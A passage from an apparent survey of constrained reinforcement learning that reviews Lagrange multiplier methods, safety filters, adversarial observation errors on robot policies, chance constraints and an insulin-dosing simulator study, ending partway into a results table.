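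The standard update can also easily make the multiplier overshoot. Each update changes the multiplier by a small step size times the excess cost, $J_C-d$. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 150 raises the multiplier by 125 times the step size, but a policy with no cost lowers it by only 25 times the step size. It therefore takes at least five zero-cost updates to undo that increase, and in the meantime the penalty is too high and the policy is overly cautious. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can never come down, because costs are never negative.

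In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trace some of the instability to making the penalty proportional to the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier is zero if the policy is under the cost limit and the largest allowed value if it's over. Small update steps soften this all-or-nothing response. Yu and colleagues changed the objective so that the exact response is gradual. On HASARD, another safety benchmark, their method met the cost limit in all six settings, and in several it had a higher average reward and a lower average cost than the human baseline.

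Other remedies borrow from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel made the multiplier respond to the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances acting on the cost and treats both earlier update rules as special cases. *SHAPO* (2026) points out that even the multiplier's starting value affects the balance between return and safety.

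Liu, Zhang and Cong's own remedy works during policy updates. If the learner predicts that an action will exceed the cost limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to that action and pulls the policy toward a nearby action with a lower predicted cost. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull, and it doesn't fall when the policy stays within the limit. The table compares SAC using an ordinary multiplier with SAC using the added guidance. The cost limit was 25, and each figure averages 500 test episodes from five seeds.

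| Task | Return, ordinary multiplier | Cost, ordinary multiplier | Return, with guidance | Cost, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (velocity) | 1,331 | 22.1 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Walker2d (velocity) | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah (velocity) | 3,322 | 195.3 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | 20.6 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 (navigation) | 34.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
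| PointButton1 (navigation) | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

Guidance tripled the return on Walker2d. Both learners had the same limit and therefore the same permitted policies, so the subset argument can't explain the difference. The ordinary multiplier produced a weak policy even though a much stronger permitted one existed. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary multiplier had a higher average return, but its cost was nearly eight times the limit. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, halving the cost came with a 9% to 10% lower return, which looks like a real trade-off. None of these comparisons included an unconstrained learner, so they don't show how much the constraint itself reduced the return.

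Liu, Zhang and Cong also tightened the limit to 5. On Ant, the guided SAC policy kept nearly all of its return, at 2,829. On PointGoal1, its average return fell from 25.6 to 18.7 and the standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 9.7, which suggests that some runs failed while others did about as well as before. When the base algorithm was TD3 instead, the guided policy's return on PointGoal1 fell only from 23.3 to 22.1. A much stricter limit therefore doesn't have to produce a much weaker policy, although it can make training less reliable.

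Constrained training doesn't always require adjusting a multiplier. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the weight of current and future rewards after each violation, as if the episode might have ended there. They used this method to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. Its gait was closest to a natural one after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an earlier method. However, they also proved that two policies can have the same survival probability and very different total costs, so the method can't always replace a cost limit.

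### Limits out of reach and paths cut off

Some limits rule out every useful policy. If the delivery robot's long route also caused a slip once in a thousand trips, a cap of zero slips would permit only staying in the depot.

In other cases a good permitted policy exists but the algorithm can't reach it. If Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) can't find a policy that meets the cost limit within one update, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) showed in *SB-TRPO* how this can keep CPO from reaching policies that earn reward when the limit is zero.

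Their example amounts to a reward that the agent can earn only by going through a door. Behind the door, it must choose between a harmless action and one that can cause harm. The best policy always goes through and picks the harmless action, so it earns the full reward without causing harm. An untrained policy mixes its actions and sometimes causes harm. It could become safer by picking the harmless action more often or by going through the door less often. Wagner and colleagues proved that CPO never raises the probability of going through above its starting value. If the agent starts out going through half the time, CPO can earn at most half of the available reward, however long it trains.

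Their alternative requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction it could make, so the rest of the update can improve the choice behind the door. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they proved that an exact version of this method reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. A practical version achieved high safety and strong task performance on Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero.

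A learner that has to stay safe during training can use only policies that would be safe in the worst case consistent with its data. Early on it has little data, so this set of policies is small and may not contain the best safe policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that a learner that looks for reward only within this set may never find that policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy and switches back to it whenever the predicted total cost would exceed the limit. It also rewards the learner for exploring where its model is uncertain, and the new data enlarge the set of policies it can safely use.

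Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER stays within the limit with high probability throughout training and that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a safe policy to start from. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car with five seeds. After training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy it started with, and it stayed within the limit throughout.

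Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety constraints can "restrict exploration too much." They studied ATACOM, a safety layer that reshapes a robot's actions near the boundary of the safe region so that the robot can't cross it. ATACOM also weakened actions that moved the robot away from the boundary, so a robot that got close had trouble leaving. They changed it to reshape an action only if the action moves the robot toward the boundary. The safety guarantee stays the same if the model of the robot and its constraints is perfect.

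They tested the change with 15 seeds on simulated air hockey and on a quadrotor that followed a moving target around an obstacle. The robots learned faster and generally ended up performing better. Violations stayed close to zero, though there were more early in training, when the looser layer allowed more movement. The change had no clear effect in one air hockey setup where the learner had to estimate the constraint from data. Much of the original weakness came from restricting actions that were already safe.

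Magliano and colleagues also trained SAC without constraints. Unconstrained SAC performed better than the constrained learner on the quadrotor and in one version of air hockey with a simplified arm, but it was still breaking the constraints at the end of training, as the subset argument would predict. With a full industrial arm, it couldn't learn air hockey at all, while the constrained learner could. This is a counterexample to the exploration premise, because the constraint layer made it possible to find useful behavior.

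### A safety filter with no long-run cost

Oh and colleagues give the main theoretical reply to the view that constraints make policies weaker. They proved that training with a perfect safety filter does not lower long-run return below that of the best safe policy.

Their setup starts with a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In each state s, the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those guaranteed to keep the system in Ω*. As before, the perfect filter φ replaces only unsafe actions.

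Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this *filtered MDP*, when the policy proposes action a, the environment responds as if the policy had chosen φ(s,a):

$$P_\phi(s'|s,a)=P(s'|s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

where P gives the probabilities of the next state s′. The learner needs no cost signal or multiplier, and it doesn't even need to know that the filter exists. It faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every action happens to be safe.

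The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one, if the algorithm's usual conditions still hold. Third, a policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP also comes within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve in the original problem, provided it runs through the same filter.

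The proof of the last part rests on one equality. The best value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value over the available actions. For any estimate V of future value,

$$\sup_{a\in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

where sup means the highest value, or the value that the actions approach if none attains it. On the left, the policy can propose anything, but the filter turns each proposal into a safe action. Since the filter never changes a safe action, the policy can still bring about every safe action by proposing it. Both sides therefore cover exactly the same outcomes. Repeating this calculation from any starting estimate converges to a single solution because γ is below 1, so the filtered problem and the safe version of the original problem have the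 same best values.

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. If a slip counts as a failure, a perfect filter turns every attempt at the short route into a trip on the long one. The delivery robot then earns 8 per trip, the most any safe policy can earn but 1.7 less than the unconstrained robot earns. This is consistent with the subset argument. The other two premises don't hold in this setting, because restricted exploration doesn't lower the final return and the learner has only one goal to optimize. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes.

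The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The designer needs a filter that matches the largest safe region exactly, and every training episode must start inside that region. Rewards must be bounded, and neither they nor the dynamics can change over time, so the theorem doesn't cover distribution shift. The same filter must also run after training, because the guarantee applies to the policy and filter together.

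The filter must also rule out any action with even a tiny chance of leading to failure. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with the Gaussian noise in Wendl and colleagues' theory, every action may have some chance of causing failure. The safe region can then be empty, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. A cost limit can still handle this case because it allows a small amount of expected harm.

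### How learned filters performed

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The observations had 72 and 40 dimensions respectively, far too many to compute the safe region exactly, so they used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy and estimate which states were safe.

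They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter switched to the backup policy if a proposed action looked unsafe according to the learned safety estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a stop without a failure. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so this check is reliable even if the backup policy is imperfect.

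Oh and colleagues compared the filtered policies with CPO and with a standard SAC learner. With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations while learning either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline had. In the Goal task, both filtered policies matched SAC's return. CPO did much worse within the 100,000 steps allowed, though it caught up after longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned a significantly higher return than the others. They suggest that the filter helped by preventing crashes into the wall, so more of the car's experience was useful.

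These results support the claim that a good filter need not weaken a policy, but the SAC baseline was also trained to avoid violations, because its episodes ended at the first one and it forfeited all later reward. The experiments therefore don't measure how much return the car could have earned by ignoring the safety rules. The count of zero violations also covers only the task policy's training. Training the backup policy took another 2 million simulator steps, 20 times the number used for Goal.

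A real filter can be too permissive, as the value-based one sometimes was, and let failures through. If it is too strict, the subset argument applies again, so the best policy it allows may earn less than the best safe policy, by an amount the theorem does not bound.

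## The view that constrained policies are fragile near the limit

A policy can stay within its limit throughout training and still break it after a very small change in conditions, because reward pushes it toward the limit. If driving faster earns more, the best permitted driver travels just under the speed limit and will break it if the speedometer reads slightly low. Similarly, the delivery robot that tosses a coin to stay at its cap of 0.005 slips per trip exceeds the cap if the slip rate on the short route rises from 1% to 1.1%. A robot that took the short route on only a quarter of its trips would stay within the cap until the slip rate doubled, but it would earn 8.43 per trip instead of 8.85.

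Liu and colleagues developed a theory of this problem for errors in the policy's observations. These errors can come from noisy sensors or from software that estimates positions incorrectly.

### Why the best permitted policy uses its whole allowance

A policy is tempting if it has a higher return than π*, the best permitted policy. Liu and colleagues first show that every tempting policy breaks the constraint. If one didn't, it would be permitted and have a higher return than π*, which is impossible.

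They then prove that if a tempting policy exists, the expected cost of π* equals the limit d exactly. Suppose it were lower. Take a tempting policy π′, whose cost must be above d, and toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode. With probability α, follow π′ for the whole episode, and otherwise follow π*, where

$$\alpha=\frac{d-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi^*)}$$

This value of α makes the expected cost of the mixture exactly d, so the mixture is permitted. It also earns more than π*, because π′ does, which contradicts the assumption that π* was the best permitted policy. For example, a delivery robot that takes the short route on 20% of its trips averages 0.002 slips per trip and a return of 8.34. If 37.5% of its trips instead follow a policy that always takes the short route, its slips rise to the cap of 0.005 per trip and its return rises to 8.85.

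The proof needs a policy that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. Liu and colleagues say that ordinary policies can also reach the limit exactly in most environments, because the combinations of return and cost they can achieve have no gaps. The result can fail if policies can't randomize. For example, a robot that must always take the same route has to choose the long one, so its cost is zero, below its cap of 0.005.

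The result also concerns expected cost, not the cost of each episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of ten others. Its average cost is 10, well under the limit of 25.

### How observation errors turn into cost

Suppose the policy sees a state that differs from the true one by at most ε, while the real state stays the same. Let L measure how sharply the policy reacts, so that an error of size ε shifts its action probabilities by at most Lε. A small L means a smooth policy, which acts similarly in similar states. For any policy that normally meets the limit, Liu and colleagues prove that the cost under such errors is at most

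$$d+2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost of a single step and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The proof first bounds the harm from one wrong observation, which is at most the shift in probability times the worst cost that could follow. It then adds up this harm over the episode, using a result from the original CPO paper about how much the costs of two similar policies can differ.

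The extra cost is zero if there is no error or if the policy ignores its observations. Otherwise the bound is very loose. For example, with γ at 0.995, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and a maximum cost of 1 per step, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 200, but the bound exceeds 200 once errors can shift the action probabilities by about an eighth of a percentage point.

The added term does not depend on the limit, so it would be the same for any equally smooth policy. The limit matters because if a policy's cost already equals d, any extra cost exceeds the limit.

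### Observation errors on six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks each. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving a corridor. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the safe region. They trained policies using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 5 per episode, then froze the policies and altered each observed quantity by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

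Some errors were random. The others came from four methods that searched at every step for the most damaging error. One picked the error that led to the action with the highest predicted cost, and another the action with the highest predicted reward. A third, older method picked the error that changed the policy's actions the most, and Liu and colleagues added a version of it that acted only when the predicted cost was high. The table gives averages over five seeds with 50 episodes each. "Worst errors" is the highest average cost among the four methods, and the last two columns describe policies trained against cost-raising errors.

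| Task | Return, no errors | Cost, no errors | Cost, random errors | Cost, worst errors | Return after robust training, no errors | Cost after robust training, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 506 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 270 | 9.0 |
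| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 310 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 122 | 9.0 |

Without errors, every ordinary policy stayed within the cost limit of 5, but under the worst errors they all far exceeded it. On Car-Run, the cost rose from 0.16 to about 184 in a 200-step episode, so the car was breaking the rules most of the time. The return also rose, from 561 to 625. Since the reward in this task is mainly the distance covered, the car was driving roughly 11% faster.

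### Errors that raise reward

The rise in return follows from the theory. If an error makes the best permitted policy earn more than usual, the robot is behaving like a tempting policy and must be breaking the constraint. A program can therefore find violations by looking only for higher reward, without knowing the constraint. The best unconstrained policy doesn't have this weakness, because no error can raise its return.

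Liu and colleagues also tried errors chosen to lower reward. On Car-Run, these reduced the return to 497 and the cost to zero. Average cost also stayed below the limit in the other three tasks where they tried such errors. Whether errors of the same size harmed safety depended on whether they raised or lowered the reward.

Violations that come with higher reward are hard to notice. Operators usually monitor task performance and set an alarm for when it gets too low, so a delivery vehicle that arrives early probably won't attract the attention that a late one would. Safety signals may give no warning before a collision.

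*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later found this pattern again in tests on some of the same released policies. As the errors on Drone-Run grew, the cost rose from 8.7 to 256 and the return rose from 829 to 964. In a driving simulator, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the return barely changed.

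However, the practical search for reward-raising errors doesn't always succeed. On Car-Circle, the errors meant to raise reward lowered the return from 447 to 296, and on Drone-Circle from 707 to 122. Both policies still broke the limit, but an operator would have noticed the drop in return. The search relies on learned estimates of future reward, and Liu and colleagues think its success depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

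### Training against errors and what it costs

To make the policies more robust, Liu and colleagues trained them on corrupted observations and applied the cost limit to their behavior under that corruption. They increased the corruption gradually from a low level, because strong corruption at the start can keep the policy from exploring.

On Car-Run, this training cut the worst cost to nearly zero and reduced the ordinary return by 10%. The return fell by 40% on Car-Circle and 56% on Drone-Circle. In five of the six tasks, the worst errors still pushed the cost above 5. Training against errors that raise the reward instead reduced the return by a similar amount and kept the cost within the limit in three tasks. Training with random errors did not protect the policy on Car-Run, where the worst cost stayed at 184.

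A method that takes less compute sometimes works. It smooths the policy by penalizing changes in its action probabilities when its observation changes slightly. On Car-Run, one version lowered the return by only 2% and kept the worst cost at 3.3, but on Ant-Circle its return was almost zero.

Fan and colleagues retested the robustly trained policies with errors chosen by a different method and as large as 0.10, at least twice the size used in the original experiments. On Car-Circle, policies trained against chosen errors had a cost of 65 to 67, compared with 97 for the ordinary policy. On Drone-Run, they did worse than the ordinary policy, with costs of 108 to 210 compared with 66. The best smoothed policy did better, with a cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle and zero on Drone-Run, but its normal return on Drone-Run was less than half that of the ordinary policy. Fan and colleagues tested one policy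 for each combination of task and training method, so luck in training may explain some of these differences. Still, robustness to the errors used in training doesn't guarantee robustness to larger or different ones.

### Whether the constraint is to blame

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that constrained policies can be fragile, but they don't show that the constraint causes the fragility, because they didn't test an unconstrained policy under the same observation errors. An unconstrained policy would probably break the speed limit even with perfect observations, so it might well have a higher cost than the constrained policy with or without the errors. Small changes in input can also cause mistakes in neural networks trained without constraints. A fair test would compare the constrained policy with an equally smooth one that had the same cost without errors but no incentive to approach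 the limit.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the results either. According to the theorem, the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit, but the Car-Run policy was fragile even though its cost was 0.16, far below the limit of 5. It was probably close to a different boundary, the speed at which cost begins. A car driving just under that speed incurs no cost, but if it goes slightly faster, it incurs cost on every step.

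The choice of algorithm also matters a lot. On Car-Run, two other constrained algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO, had worst costs of about 27 and 23, compared with 184 for PPO with a multiplier. Their normal returns were 5% to 9% lower, which would fit with them staying farther from the boundary.

A policy can be exactly at its limit without being fragile. The delivery robot with a cap of zero slips always takes the long route, where it never slips, so it is at its cap. Rain on the short route doesn't affect it. A policy at its limit is fragile only if a likely change in conditions would make it exceed that limit.

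It is unclear how often the worst errors would occur without someone choosing them. With random errors, the ordinary policy stayed within its limit on Ant-Run and Ant-Circle but exceeded it in the other four tasks, with costs between 14 and 30, so ordinary sensor noise could be enough in some systems. When Fan and colleagues tested a real robot car, random errors made no visible difference to safety, but chosen errors of the same size drove the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The car's policy had been close to its allowance, exceeding the speed limit on 4.2% of steps with a training target of 5%.

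Liu and colleagues trained SAC with a multiplier and four different entropy weights, and larger weights did not make the policies safer under chosen errors in observations. This doesn't contradict Eysenbach and Levine's theorems, which show that the entropy bonus protects against some changes in reward and dynamics but don't cover errors in observations.

### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the one that matters, d. If an engineer expects errors to add at most m to the cost, training with a limit of d − m leaves room for them. The Lagrange multiplier can be used to estimate the lost reward, which is about 0.43 per trip for the delivery robot if its cap of 0.005 is halved.

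The hard part is choosing m. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) studies a policy that estimates the properties of the real environment from a limited amount of data. It proves that the policy's cost is at most

$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N)$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in that estimate after N real samples and $L_c$ measures how quickly expected cost changes with the estimate. A margin of $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$ would therefore be enough, and it could shrink as data accumulate. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate both quantities.

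A stricter cost limit may also fail to keep a car far enough below the speed limit. A car that drives just under the speed limit already has almost no cost, so reducing the Car-Run cost limit from 5 to 2 would change little. Lowering the speed at which cost begins would make the car slow down. Fan and colleagues found that slower cars were safer. The FOCOPS policies they tested had returns 7% to 15% below the ordinary policy's and incurred no cost under errors of up to 0.10, while the ordinary policy's cost reached about 59. With errors of 0.20, the slower cars' costs rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. But driving slower doesn't protect against every kind of error, since Liu and colleagues' own methods raised the cost of FOCOPS policies to about 25 with errors of only 0.05.

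*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) gives an example of adding a safety margin to a physical limit. Robot grippers had to handle a part without crushing it. In simulation, limiting their horizontal movement to 2 cm kept the force below 30 newtons, but the real hardware differed from the simulator, so the same policy could squeeze too hard. The engineers trained the policy for another 200,000 steps with tighter limits of 1.5 cm and 1 cm, which prevented damage on the real hardware.

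Margins are especially important for policies that learn in a simulator and must be safe as soon as they leave it, the problem that *SPiDR* (2025) addresses. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tested SPiDR, CPO and a new method, Dejavu, on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, got the highest reward but often exceeded the limit. SPiDR stayed safe but got less reward than Dejavu. The paper also shows that with a smaller margin in simulation, it can take more effort to verify that a policy is safe, because the guaranteed gap between its cost and the limit is smaller.

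### Limits on the probability of a violation

Several papers from 2026 replace the limit on average cost with a limit on the probability of a bad episode, called a *chance constraint*. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require that

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

so that the total cost of an episode exceeds d with probability at most δ. Their algorithm estimates the environment from samples, calculates a cautious upper estimate of each policy's violation probability, and accepts only policies that pass with some room to spare. If no policy passes, it returns none.

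Policies near the limit provably need more data to certify. If ρ is the margin between a policy's violation probability and the limit δ, the data needed for the safety check grow in proportion to 1/ρ², so halving the margin takes four times as much data. A second proof shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes a solver that can find the best policy among those that pass the check.

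In a simulated power network, Lu and Yi used this method to control a battery while keeping the probability of too much overload below 15%. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the algorithm found the best policy, which returned 4.464, in all 60 trials. With fewer samples, it often chose a more cautious policy that returned 4.452, less than 0.3% below the best. The best policy under an average-cost limit strict enough to guarantee the same 15% bound returned 4.455.

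Under a chance constraint, a policy can still benefit from failing as often as the constraint allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One uses no energy but always fails, and the other uses 1 unit of energy and succeeds half the time. If the system has to succeed at least 25% of the time, the policy that uses the least energy chooses each action with equal probability and succeeds exactly 25% of the time. It could succeed more often by always choosing the second action, but that would use more energy.

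Schmid and colleagues suggest counting only the energy used in successful attempts, because the battery charge a drone saves by crashing is of no use. Failing on purpose then no longer reduces the energy counted. In their example, always trying is as good as the mixed policy under the new objective, and always trying succeeds 50% of the time. They also simulated a robot that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.6. Under the usual objective, the robot sometimes gave up to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new objective, its successful trips used an average of 19.7 units of energy instead of 21.8, although its failed trips could use more.

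A chance constraint can also be hard to learn from. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) wanted robots to stay safe for whole episodes with high probability, but found that a signal recording only whether an episode was safe tended to stall learning, perhaps because it gave the policy too little information. They instead limited the average cost, strictly enough to guarantee the chance constraint when future costs aren't discounted. For example, if the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most 0.05, the probability of any unsafe step is at most 5%.

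The substitute can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a drone stays in its safe area in 99% of episodes but leaves it for 100 steps in the other 1%. Its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, far above 0.05. Mestres and colleagues also made the cost rise slightly as the robot approached the edge of the safe region, which gives the policy an incentive to stay away from it.

They used this cost to train a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. In the squatting task, their method had a very similar return to PPO with a multiplier, but fewer violations. It had a higher return and fewer violations than CPO. The trained policies then worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further learning. Mestres and colleagues proved that violations during training stay below a calculable bound with high probability, and that tightening the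 constraint by that bound would remove them. Their experiments didn't meet all the theorem's assumptions, including the number of trial episodes required for each update.

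## Do limits learned in training hold in new conditions?

If constraints make policies more robust, a policy that learned to respect a limit in one environment should still respect it, or nearly so, in a similar one. Tests with false observations check this only indirectly, because the environment still behaves as it did in training. Kwon and colleagues changed the environment by training policies to manage diabetes in one simulated patient and then testing them on others.

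### One patient in training, nine in the test

Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it, and both take hours to have their full effect. Every five minutes, the policy in this simulator reads a glucose sensor and related quantities, such as the amount of insulin still active, and can recommend an insulin dose, a meal, or neither. It can't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food, and both differ between patients.

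The study covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient in one-day episodes. Five of the algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO, PCPO and CRPO correct the policy updates directly. They then tested the policies, without further learning, on nine unseen patients per group for seven days.

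*Time in range* is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The *risk index* measures how dangerous the readings are. For a glucose level G, it is

$$r=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\,\big[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big]$$

averaged over time. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the target range. Below the range it climbs much faster: a reading of 54, only 16 below the range, scores about 18, the same as a reading of 232.

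| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
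| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On their training patients, seven algorithms kept glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time, with a risk index below 5. On unseen patients, none of the seven met either threshold. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO didn't get worse, but only because it had never learned to control glucose.

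Most of the errors on new patients were low-glucose events, which are more dangerous than high-glucose events. Among unseen type 1 patients, CPO's rate of low-glucose events was 12.4%, compared with 0.3% for high-glucose events. This suggests that the policies had learned doses that suited their training patients but were too large for many others.

### How much of the drop comes from the constraint

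The study includes no unconstrained learner in its main results or appendix, so it can't show whether constrained policies lose more or less than policies trained on reward alone. It shows only that a constraint did not prevent a substantial loss.

Kwon and colleagues' reward design makes the missing comparison especially important. An action earns reward mainly by lowering the patient's predicted risk over the next two hours, and the cost comes from the same risk formula. A policy that ignored the cost would still be strongly rewarded for keeping glucose in range, so there may be no tempting policy here. In that case, the drop looks more like ordinary overfitting to the peculiarities of the one training example than a result of reward pushing the policy up to its limit.

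Training on a single patient is also a severe test, because one patient's data can't show which of that patient's reactions are typical. Kwon and colleagues chose this setup because data on individual patients are scarce in practice, but it gives little evidence of how a policy trained on nine patients would perform on a tenth.

Training limited the total cost per episode to 100, but the comparison between patients reports clinical outcomes instead of that cost. It shows that safety got worse on new patients, but not how far the policies exceeded their training limit or whether all of them did.

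### Checking each dose before the patient takes it

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter to the trained policies. The filter uses a separate neural network to predict the patient's glucose over the next two hours. This network has learned a set of typical glucose curves and fits a weighted combination of them to each patient's recent readings, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

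At each decision, the filter does the following:

1. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and pushes the policy to recommend a snack.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small prediction errors in this zone made the filter overreact.
3. Otherwise, it takes the insulin doses the policy rates highest, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts the lowest and highest glucose that would follow.
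4. It penalizes any combination whose predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high. Even the lightest penalty divides the odds of choosing that combination by about 150.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues proved that if the network overestimates glucose by more than ε with probability at most α, then any dose that passes a threshold of 70 + ε keeps glucose above 70 for the two hours with probability at least 1 − α. The margin is more than twice the network's typical error of 4.4 in their main accuracy test. In a further test on unseen patients, however, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 and exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups, so the guarantee may not cover patients in those groups.

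The filter still helped in most cases. In type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range by 14.2 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 patients, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO barely changed. The two type 2 gains are the largest, though. In a separate set of runs averaged over all three forms of diabetes, CPO gained 3.5 points and PPO-Lagrangian 5.6. These gains barely shrank when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations.

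With the filter, CPO kept type 2 patients who used a pump in range 95% of the time, compared with an average of 87% for its training patients without the filter. So the filter did more than restore the performance the policy had lost. It added a forecast, which the policy never had, and may also have added more varied experience, since it is unclear whether the network's training data included the test patients.

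The filter also had a side effect that time in range doesn't measure. For type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose less steady under three algorithms. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4 to 5.5 percentage points, while time in range rose by only 0.7 to 4.5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue snacks, which cause sudden jumps in glucose. They consider the trade-off acceptable because it avoids dangerous lows, but they also cite evidence that unstable glucose itself contributes to complications.

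### Why fixed rules often did harm

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a filter from rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. It forces a snack when glucose is below 70, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is active. The table shows how each filter changed PPO-Lagrangian's results on unseen patients. The figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main results.

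| Patients | Filter | Time in range (%) | Risk index | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
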